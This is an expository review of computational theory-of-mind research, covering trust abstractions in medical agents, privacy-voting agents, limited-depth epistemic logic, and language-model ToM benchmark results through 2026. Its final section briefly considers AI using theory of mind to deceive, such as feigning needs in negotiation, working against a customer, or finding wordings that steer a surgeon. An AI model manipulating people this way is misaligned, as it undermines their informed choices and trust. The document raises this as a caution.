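A starts with lines 1 to 3 and the action rule in line 5. The closure principle turns line 2 into "if A believes that the patient is lying, A believes that he does not trust the doctor", which combines with line 1 to give line 4. Lines 3 and 4 meet the condition in line 5, so A gives the warning. Two more action rules each add one item to this condition. A knows that the doctor has an interview result, so it warns her about relying on that result. A also knows of another doctor, so it proposes consulting that doctor.

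The abstraction removes one level of reasoning. Trust(C,D) is a single item in the logic, so A only has to attribute one belief to the doctor, which is first-order theory of mind. If the model represented the patient's trust as a set of beliefs about the doctor, A would need second-order theory of mind to represent what the doctor thinks the patient believes.

Line 2 is the weak point of the example. Erdogan and colleagues mention that the patient may be lying out of shame. Such a patient may trust his doctor completely, and the agent would then give a false warning. The rule is only a belief, so the agent could drop it, but nothing in the example would lead it to do so.

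### Trust and disagreement

In another example from the journal version, an abstraction rule lets agent A trust D because A knows that D is a doctor and that they are working together on a diagnosis. To trust A, D may also want to see that it communicates well and has good medical capabilities, so A checks what it believes about her views on these points.

Erdogan, Verbrugge and Yolum (2024), in *Computational Theory of Mind with Abstractions for Effective Human-Agent Collaboration*, use the two judgments to choose the agent's response when it and the doctor disagree about a diagnosis:

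| | The doctor trusts the agent | The doctor does not trust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent trusts the doctor** | Talk it through and decide together | Agree with the doctor |
| **The agent does not trust the doctor** | Try to persuade the doctor | Advise consulting another doctor |

The part of the program that picks the response uses only the abstractions and cannot access the beliefs behind them. The decision therefore takes little computation, but the strength of the evidence in a given case can affect the response only if it first changes someone's trust. For example, an agent with a clear scan result would defer to a doctor it trusts if the doctor did not trust it.

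### Limits of the logic

Erdogan and colleagues say that abstractions can oversimplify and do not suit situations where precision matters most. Maintaining them may take more effort than it saves when the setting hardly changes or decisions are rare, and they may lag behind when the setting changes very fast. The medical example is not an obvious fit, because diagnosis often demands precision.

The journal version also leaves open how an agent should give up an abstraction. Suppose A trusts D because she is a doctor, and then learns that she has made critical mistakes. Under another rule, critical mistakes rule out trust, so A now believes that it does not trust her. But she is still a doctor and they still work together, so the role rule still implies that A trusts her. The logic does not allow anyone to believe both a statement and its negation, so A has to drop something. The authors suggest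 existing theories of belief revision as a possible solution, but consider the details outside the paper's scope.

A further problem concerns the closure principle, which suits a program better than a person. A program can draw every conclusion that its rules allow, but the model applies the same principle to the human doctor. Suppose she has noticed that the patient lied, and she also believes that patients who lie to her do not trust her. She is busy, has not put the two together, and still assumes that he trusts her. If A knows about both beliefs, the logic makes it conclude that she believes he does not trust her:

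$$B_A B_D\,Lie(C,D),\quad B_A B_D(Lie(C,D) \to \neg Trust(C,D)) \;\Rightarrow\; B_A B_D \neg Trust(C,D)$$

A then cannot also hold line 3 of the table above, so it does not warn a doctor who needs a warning. The paper's examples avoid this problem because A never derives one of the doctor's beliefs from her other beliefs. The problem would appear once A started to predict her reasoning, which is what a theory of mind is for. A possible remedy is to keep the closure principle for the agent and drop it for people.

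### When to revise an abstraction

*Effective Maintenance of Computational Theory of Mind for Human-AI Collaboration* (Erdogan, Dignum and Verbrugge, 2024) examines when an agent should revise its abstractions, since an agent that revised them after every new observation would lose much of the benefit of having them. Erdogan's team simulated both the agent doctor and the human doctor and compared three triggers for revision: a fixed schedule, a change in a particular belief, and the start of a deliberation with the partner. They measured "abstraction-effectiveness", the number of up-to-date abstractions used in deliberations divided by the number of updates. The best strategy was to wait until just before a deliberation and revise an abstraction only if something relevant to it had changed.

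The measure is defined in a way that gives higher scores to agents that update only when needed. Suppose three agents each deliberate ten times in 100 rounds, using one abstraction each time, and something relevant has changed before four of the deliberations. An agent that updates in every round scores 10/100 = 0.1, one that updates before every deliberation scores 10/10 = 1, and one that updates only when needed scores 10/4 = 2.5, although all three have correct information every time they deliberate. The measure also does not include the effort of noticing that something relevant has changed.

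The team then studied how an agent can keep its model of its partner accurate. Truthful communication between the partners was important and worked better when it was comprehensive. Agents also had to act to bring about the abstractions they wanted, for example by demonstrating their abilities to a doctor who doubted them. Erdogan and colleagues report these results only in words, without effect sizes.

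### Privacy in group photos

In *Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind*, Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues (2025) give full figures for a different problem, in which four people in a group photo disagree about posting it online. Each person has a software agent that votes for or against sharing and backs its vote with a bid. The side with the higher total bid wins.

The designs draw on an earlier study in which 40 people each played 16 such rounds against three programs with preset choices. After seeing how the others had voted, players could revise their vote and bid. They changed their vote in 52 of the 640 rounds, 36 times from sharing to not sharing. In 79 rounds they kept their vote and raised their bid, mostly to keep a picture private.

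The team used these patterns to build a baseline agent that considers only its own preferences and three kinds of agent that also predict the others' votes. The majority-conforming agent votes with the expected majority. The preference-advocating agent keeps its own vote and bids more when it expects to be outnumbered. The privacy-preserving agent does the same when it prefers to keep a photo private, but gives up a preference for sharing if it expects the majority to object.

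All three agents start by assuming that the others have the same preferences as they do. In a learning version of each, the agent estimates the probability that others will share a given kind of picture. It updates this estimate after each vote using the same rule as de Weerd's zero-order tables, with a learning speed of 0.1. Erdogan's team classes these agents as first-order, but by de Weerd's standard the learned predictions are zero-order because they rest only on how the others voted.

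Each agent played 1,000 rounds with three simple agents that always voted and bid according to their own preferences. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Agent | Rounds where its vote matched the outcome | Units spent | Own privacy violated | Another agent's privacy violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 607 | 5,022 | 190 | 365 |
| Majority-conforming | 628 | 1,806 | 249 | 376 |
| Majority-conforming, learning | 868 | 2,378 | 246 | 368 |
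| Preference-advocating | 710 | 9,022 | 135 | 362 |
| Preference-advocating, learning | 783 | 8,763 | 106 | 375 |
| Privacy-preserving | 668 | 5,398 | 144 | 274 |
| Privacy-preserving, learning | 818 | 5,363 | 110 | 225 |

A violation is a round in which the group shared a photo against the preference of the agent, or of at least one of the others. The majority-conforming agent suffered more violations of its own privacy than the baseline. Learning made it much better at matching the outcome but hardly reduced the violations, because it used its better predictions to go along with the others. The preference-advocating agents protected themselves, at a high price, but did little to protect the others. Only the privacy-preserving agents improved privacy for all parties in these results, although Erdogan and colleagues conclude that theory of mind does so.

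Even these agents' success is hard to attribute to theory of mind alone. They change their votes only to favour privacy, and the measure counts photos shared against someone's wishes but not photos withheld when everyone wanted to share them. An agent that always voted against sharing would also reduce violations, without predicting what others would do, but the team did not include one for comparison. The authors acknowledge as further limitations that the other three agents bid very simply and that the learning agents use one model for all three.

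### Erdogan's thesis

Erdogan defended his thesis, *Computational Theory of Mind for Effective Hybrid Intelligence*, at Utrecht in May 2026. It brings this work together and adds "relational operators", which describe how abstractions such as trust, respect and suspicion affect one another. In the journal version, designers had to settle conflicts between these abstractions by hand. For instance, one of its action rules makes the agent accept a diagnosis it would otherwise dispute, because its trust in the doctor is high.

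The thesis summary describes tests in simulations and a case study on privacy, but no trial with human partners. The 40 people in the photo study helped shape the agents but did not play with them. In 2025 Erdogan and colleagues still listed tests with people as future work, and noted that the approach assumes health professionals will accept a program as a collaborator.

### Logic with limited depth

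Jakob Dirk Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd at Groningen, with Catholijn Jonker of Delft and Leiden, compared their models with human data. *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* (Top, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) starts from an extension of epistemic logic that covers what people learn from public statements. In this logic, when someone truthfully announces something, everyone discards the possible worlds in which it is false.

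Their test case is Aces and Eights, a game for three players with four aces and four eights. Each player gets two cards and sees only the other players' cards. The players take turns announcing whether they know their own cards. Suppose Ann has two aces, Bob has two eights, and Carol has one of each. Carol sees Ann's and Bob's cards, so she considers three worlds possible, in which she has two eights, two aces, or one of each.

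Ann says that she does not know her cards. If Carol had two eights, Ann would see all four eights and know that she had two aces, so Carol discards that world. Bob then says that he does not know his either. If Carol had two aces, Bob would see all four aces and know that he had two eights. Only one world is left, so Carol knows that she has an ace and an eight.

Standard public announcement logic assumes that players can continue such reasoning to any depth. Top's team gives each player an order of theory of mind, which drops by one each time the player takes someone else's perspective. Reasoning about one's own knowledge does not lower the order. Ann therefore needs only second-order theory of mind to reason about $K_A K_A K_B K_B K_B K_A p$, since the perspective changes twice, from Ann to Bob and back. Carol can solve the example above if she has first-order theory of mind. If she has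 only zero-order theory of mind, she ignores both announcements, because they concern what other people know, and still considers all three worlds possible.

The data came from an online experiment by Cedegao and colleagues, in which each participant played ten games with two computer players that reasoned perfectly. After exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks, 211 of the 306 participants remained. Cedegao's models limited how many steps a player could take from one possible world to the next. Top's team objected that this limit still lets a player switch perspectives without end.

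The new models accounted for about three-quarters of participants' decisions, and the team estimated that most participants used second-order theory of mind, a higher level than earlier research had found. The participants had passed attention checks and earned a bonus for each game they solved, which may have raised their level. The models do not allow for careless mistakes, so some of the remaining quarter of decisions may be such mistakes rather than a different way of reasoning.

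Limiting the depth of reasoning solves only part of the problem with the closure principle. Top's players still draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, up to their order of theory of mind. These models therefore also cannot represent the busy doctor who has not connected two of her own beliefs, since connecting them requires no theory of mind. The cognitive models of children's reasoning come closer, because each step in them takes time and can fail.

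### Common ground as a shortcut

Another way to save effort is to stop modelling a partner once cooperation runs smoothly. Drivers in the same country share a rule about which side of the road to use and rarely think about each other's beliefs until someone breaks it. The knowledge, conventions and rules that partners assume they share are their common ground. Some researchers argue that people need higher-order theory of mind to establish common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark held that people rely on common ground first and model each other's perspectives only when it fails.

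*Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) reports a Leiden-led, Centre-funded simulation based on Clark's view. Two agents played The Game, a cooperative card game with 98 cards numbered 2 to 99. Players take turns adding at least two cards to piles that count up from 1 or down from 100, and their score is the number of cards they play. They may not tell each other which cards they hold. If one player moves a pile too far, the other's cards may become unplayable.

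The agents differed in how eager they were to play extra cards. Each adjusted its eagerness after watching its partner, and adjusted its strategy to the scores. An agent assumed common ground and stopped updating once its partner's behaviour had stopped changing and its own changes no longer affected the score.

Over 100 rounds of 50 games, the pairs reached scores of 87 to 90 and kept them after they stopped updating. Cooperative play also beat a self-centred strategy over 30 rounds (t = 14.9, p < 0.0001). The reported standard error of 0.174 implies a reliable but small difference of about 2.6 cards per game.

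The shortcut failed when an agent assumed common ground that did not exist. The pair then returned to self-centred play, slowly if one agent was wrong and quickly if both were. An agent could stop this only by modelling its partner again. Even a stable pair could get stuck with a mediocre strategy, because neither agent was still looking for a better one.

The agents in this experiment have a limited theory of mind, which van der Meulen and colleagues call implicit because the agents adapt to each other's play without representing each other's beliefs. The result shows that two agents can stop adapting once they have settled into a routine in an unchanging game. A human partner may change strategy with practice, as the students in the Groningen games did, so an agent that had stopped adapting would need some way to detect the change. The team plans to let its agents discuss their strategies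 and to test the agents with people.

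## Whether AI needs a theory of mind to cooperate with people

The Centre's models rest on the view that a machine works better with people if it reasons about what they think. Verbrugge defends this view in her interview with Vlek. Her argument runs roughly as follows, with step 3 added because the conclusion needs it:

1. People who work together reason about each other's beliefs, wishes and intentions.
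2. People are far from perfectly logical, do not always want to work together and do not always mean well. A program that assumes a logical and willing partner will therefore mispredict them.
3. A teammate that mispredicts people cannot work well with them.
4. So an AI system that joins a team of people must model their minds too.

Verbrugge's example of cooperation is a robotic arm that holds a camera during an operation to show the surgeon close-up footage on a screen. The arm could anticipate what the surgeon will do next, or ask whether to look from the other side. It could also estimate that the surgeon is getting tired and suggest that a colleague take over. Verbrugge says with a laugh that a surgeon would never listen to that suggestion, which is why she wants such systems to understand how people think.

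According to a picture caption in the interview, AI "would have to understand its human team mates" to really work in a team, which would make theory of mind necessary. Verbrugge herself makes a weaker claim, that an AI that understands why people are reluctant is "better able to work with these people". The robotic arm supports the weaker claim, because an arm that moved only on command would still help the surgeon, and an arm could learn from recordings of operations which camera angle usually comes next. Predicting how a particular surgeon will take advice comes closer to theory of mind, though a program could learn some of that from earlier refusals.

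Whether theory of mind is necessary also depends on what counts as having it. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, a Leiden-led draft by van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), separates behaviour from mechanism. Someone who opens a door for a colleague may have thought about what the colleague wants or may do it out of habit, and an onlooker cannot tell which. The strong claim is easier to defend if it means that a machine must take account of what its partners know and want, by whatever method, than if it means that the machine must reason explicitly about their minds.

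### Four misconceptions about building it

The same draft describes four deliberately exaggerated misconceptions among AI researchers and gives advice on each. One is that people have a theory of mind module and machines should have one too. A care robot would need theory of mind to find out what a patient wants, see why the patient is moving to the right, and notice a lie about medicine, which are quite different skills. In a review of 40 brain studies, two regions were active most consistently, but regions involved in attention and in telling oneself from others also took part in over half of the tasks. The draft recommends building separate functions for distinct skills, or letting theory of mind emerge from several social skills working together. The brain's organization doesn't determine how a machine should be built, and the draft does not rule out dedicated modules. Its more practical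 warning is that a program with one such skill does not have theory of mind in general.

Not every social interaction requires theory of mind, let alone a high order of it. Suppose a colleague in a hot office asks you to open the window. You get up without thinking about why they asked, and wonder about the request only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window than you are. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore advise that AI systems rely on scripts and simple rules by default and reason about minds only when needed. They reserve higher orders of theory of mind for systems that are experts themselves or oversee human experts.

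This advice weakens the Centre's argument. Because people often cooperate without modelling each other, human cooperation does not show that a machine must model its partners. The draft also cites programs that work without an explicit theory of mind. One learned from records of human play to negotiate in Colored Trails about as well as agents that reason about their partners. The chess program Maia, trained on human games, correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options. However, the common-ground agents described earlier had to model each other before they could stop doing so.

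The third misconception is that all theory of mind is the same. People more easily understand the minds of people similar to them. Autistic people, for example, may have less trouble understanding each other than understanding non-autistic people, who also have trouble understanding them. Theory of mind also develops differently across cultures. Iranian and Chinese children tend to learn that people can know different things before learning that they can believe different things, while children in more individualistic cultures tend to learn these in the opposite order. A machine differs from people far more than they differ from each other, and a human-like voice or face can hide this. The paper's advice is "Do not fake it". Developers should explain how the system turns information into action, and the system should state its intentions and how it interprets what the person is doing. Users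 can then build a "theory of AI mind". The alternative, which the paper describes as much harder, is to build a system that really does work like a human.

The last misconception, which mainly concerns large language models, is that current systems already have theory of mind. The advice is to test systems in real social situations that contain something unexpected, instead of relying on tests designed for children.

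### Language models on story tests, 2023 to 2025

Language models above a certain size passed the classic false-belief tests, but the tests and their answers were widely available online. For *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), a Leiden study without Verbrugge, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues therefore rewrote standard tests and gave them to eleven models and to children aged seven to ten. The tests also covered non-literal language and nested intentions. GPT models trained to follow instructions did better than the other models and often better than the children. The researchers suggest that this training helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which takes the other person and the context into account.

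Small changes to a story could still make a model fail. In 2024 de Weerd told Vlek about a version in which Anne puts Sally's marble in a transparent box. ChatGPT still answered that Sally did not know the marble had moved, although she could see it. Models of that period also often failed to apply their correct answers about mental states. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 answered about 90% of questions about mental states correctly. It correctly predicted the characters' behaviour only about half the time, and correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable about 15% of the time.

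### What 2026 models can do

These results no longer describe the best models. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on BigToM, a set of first-order belief stories. It answered 99% of 400 questions correctly when told to reason step by step. On Hi-ToM, whose questions go up to the fourth order, it scored 77.75% overall and 71.25% on the fourth-order questions.

With a method called RecToM, its score on Hi-ToM rose to 100%. For a question about what Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks, the method lists the events and the state of the world after each one. It then removes what Elizabeth could not observe and fills the gaps by assuming that her beliefs stay the same until she learns something new. It repeats these two steps on Elizabeth's version of events to construct Isabella's, which gives the answer. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs obey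 a standard logic that includes the closure principle used in ToMA, so the method would misjudge the busy doctor in the same way.

A high score on a fourth-order question doesn't always show fourth-order reasoning. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move together, that one event gives the answer. The paper defines a question's effective order as

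$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}|$$

where k is the number of people in the chain and $s_j$ is the latest event that determines the belief formed by the first j of them. The formula counts distinct events. By this definition, the question of where Sally thinks that Anne thinks the marble is has an effective order of one, because Sally's placing of the marble in the basket settles both steps. In the chocolate story used with the Groningen five-year-olds, the move to the toy box determines Ayla's own belief and the original placing in the drawer determines what she thinks Murat believes, so the effective order is two.

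Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. You's team wrote 1,000 new questions in which every step depends on a different event. These are the percentages of correct answers from four models without extended thinking, and from 20 people in a pilot study:

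| | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

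Extended thinking raised the models' average to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. Giving the models seven options to choose from also raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the new story-form questions from 35.2% to 89.2%, but hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's. The comparison with people is rough because the human participants answered questions about only three stories and could not reread them.

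When two smaller models answered second-order questions wrongly, they usually gave the belief of the last person named, which was also the most common mistake among the five-year-olds in Groningen. Accuracy rose sharply when a model only had to record who saw what and who knew about it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs. With this division of work and extended thinking, the four larger models averaged 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth.

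Fourth-order reasoning probably matters little for cooperation with people, because most people seldom reason that deeply and a partner rarely needs to. The lower scores at the first and second orders matter more, but they too come from stories in which the model is an outside observer and nobody reacts to its answers.

### The case for mutual adaptation

Yin and colleagues, at Arizona State University, consider this kind of testing misguided. In their view, a high score shows that a model can reproduce patterns in how people write about minds, but even a perfect score would not show how a person and a machine perform together. People treat the machine as if it had a mind and adjust to it, while the machine builds a statistical model of their behaviour. If each side can predict the other well enough, they can cooperate. On this view, researchers should study how people and machines change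 each other instead of trying to raise scores on theory of mind tests.

The programs for Colored Trails and chess support this case more strongly than the paper does, because they respond well to people without representing what those people believe. The surgeon's robotic arm could be another example. A surgeon who knows exactly when the arm will move can plan around it, even if the arm doesn't model the surgeon's thoughts.

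The disagreement with the Centre is partly about words. Yin's team accepts that a system which tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour has theory of mind "in a narrow technical sense", and objects mainly to equating this with human understanding based on bodily experience. The Centre claims only the technical kind for its models. Yin's team also emphasises the user's understanding of the machine, which fits the advice from Leiden and Groningen to help people build a theory of AI mind. The two sides still disagree about whether a machine that reasons about beliefs achieves more with people than one that only learns their habits.

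### Trials with human partners

Yin's main evidence comes from an experiment in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In it, 68 people each shared a kitchen with an AI partner and made burgers in a version of the video game Overcooked. Each person played three games with a GPT-4o mini agent that had a theory of mind module and three with one that did not. The module regularly read the history of the game, described the person's habits, such as a preference for urgent orders, and suggested how the agent should adjust.

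The module made no significant difference to the teams' scores. Among players who could not exchange messages, the average best score was 180.8 with the module and 177.2 without it. Players felt that the agent with the module understood them better, but the effect was small (d = 0.34). Two-way messaging lowered scores, and players said messages added to their workload.

Yin's team concludes that people's understanding of the agent was what mattered, and that pretending AI has a theory of mind may even hinder cooperation. The experiment supports neither point well. Players understood the agent with the module slightly better but did not score higher. The harm came from messaging, whether or not the agent had the module. Zhang and colleagues also compared each person's best score out of three games, which could hide a benefit in the early games, when the partners did not yet know each other.

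In a broader comparison, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that better test scores brought little benefit. They applied two prompting methods and two kinds of further training that improve scores on theory of mind tests to the older models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. None brought a significant improvement in simulated conversations about maths, coding and document editing. In emotional support conversations, GPT-4o's overall rating rose from 7.37 to at most 7.58, while further training lowered Llama's ratings for safety and ethics in some of these conversations. When 100 people talked to the models about problems such as a job crisis and ranked the replies, they showed no significant preference for the enhanced versions.

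Two results are more favourable. In *DPMT* (2025), an agent with several layers of theory of mind achieved the best scores with human partners on all three maps of a cooperative game, but those partners had been told to follow a fixed strategy. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how a user would reply to its draft and to revise the draft before showing it. The model reached 79.6% accuracy on maths problems, compared with 74.1% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of that gain came from the drafting procedure, since the same system reached 77.8% without prediction training. With prediction training, users also had to write 8% fewer replies in coding tasks and 17% fewer in writing tasks. However, another language model simulated the users, and the system predicted their words rather than their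 beliefs.

### The best reply for the Centre

These experiments mostly used tasks in which a machine could do well without theory of mind. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection to ASIST, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. ASIST gave AI helpers theory of mind or similar reasoning, but people and machines could complete the tasks without it, perhaps even optimally. The paper argues that a fair test needs a complex situation in which the partners have different information, so they must reason about each other to succeed.

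The same objection applies to the kitchen experiment. Both players could see every ingredient, every order and each other's position, so neither could hold a false belief about the kitchen for long. The agent had to guess which burger its partner was making, but it could often wait and see. A fully stated maths problem leaves even less to infer about the user's mind.

Another point in the Centre's favour is that Verbrugge's argument is about people who are illogical, reluctant or ill-intentioned, whereas the players in the kitchen wanted a high score and received a bonus for it. Willing people can make up for a machine's lack of insight by adapting to it. This may explain why the agents with theory of mind did best with partners who did not adapt. In *DPMT* these were people with a fixed strategy. Zhang's team also tested its agent with a rule-based program, and the average score was 136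 with the module and 115.5 without it. This is weak evidence, because each version played only ten games and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. If the explanation is right, a machine would gain most from theory of mind when its partner cannot or will not adapt, as with a surgeon who ignores advice.

This reply supports the weak claim for certain partners and tasks, but not the strong one, because a machine might still learn a stubborn surgeon's habits without reasoning about the surgeon's beliefs. To test which claim holds, researchers would have to compare an agent that models beliefs with an equally capable agent that learns only behaviour, and pair each with people whose goals or information differ from the agent's.

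### The same ability in a competitor

Theory of mind does not make a machine cooperative. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that it helps in both collaboration and competition, and helps even more when the two are mixed. In Colored Trails, for example, second-order agents could pretend to need a chip. An AI system acting for a seller could use the same reasoning against a customer.

Ill-intentioned partners are therefore a reason to give machines theory of mind, but also a reason for caution. A machine that can work out what someone wants it to believe is harder to deceive, but it is also better able to deceive others. In the operating room, a robotic arm that predicted its surgeon would reject a direct suggestion to rest could look for a wording that works. Whether this helps or manipulates the surgeon depends on the arm's goal and on whether the surgeon can find out why it chose those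 words. The Centre's aim that AI systems should explain their choices addresses the surgeon's need to find out why, but theory of mind does not ensure that the arm's goal is a good one.
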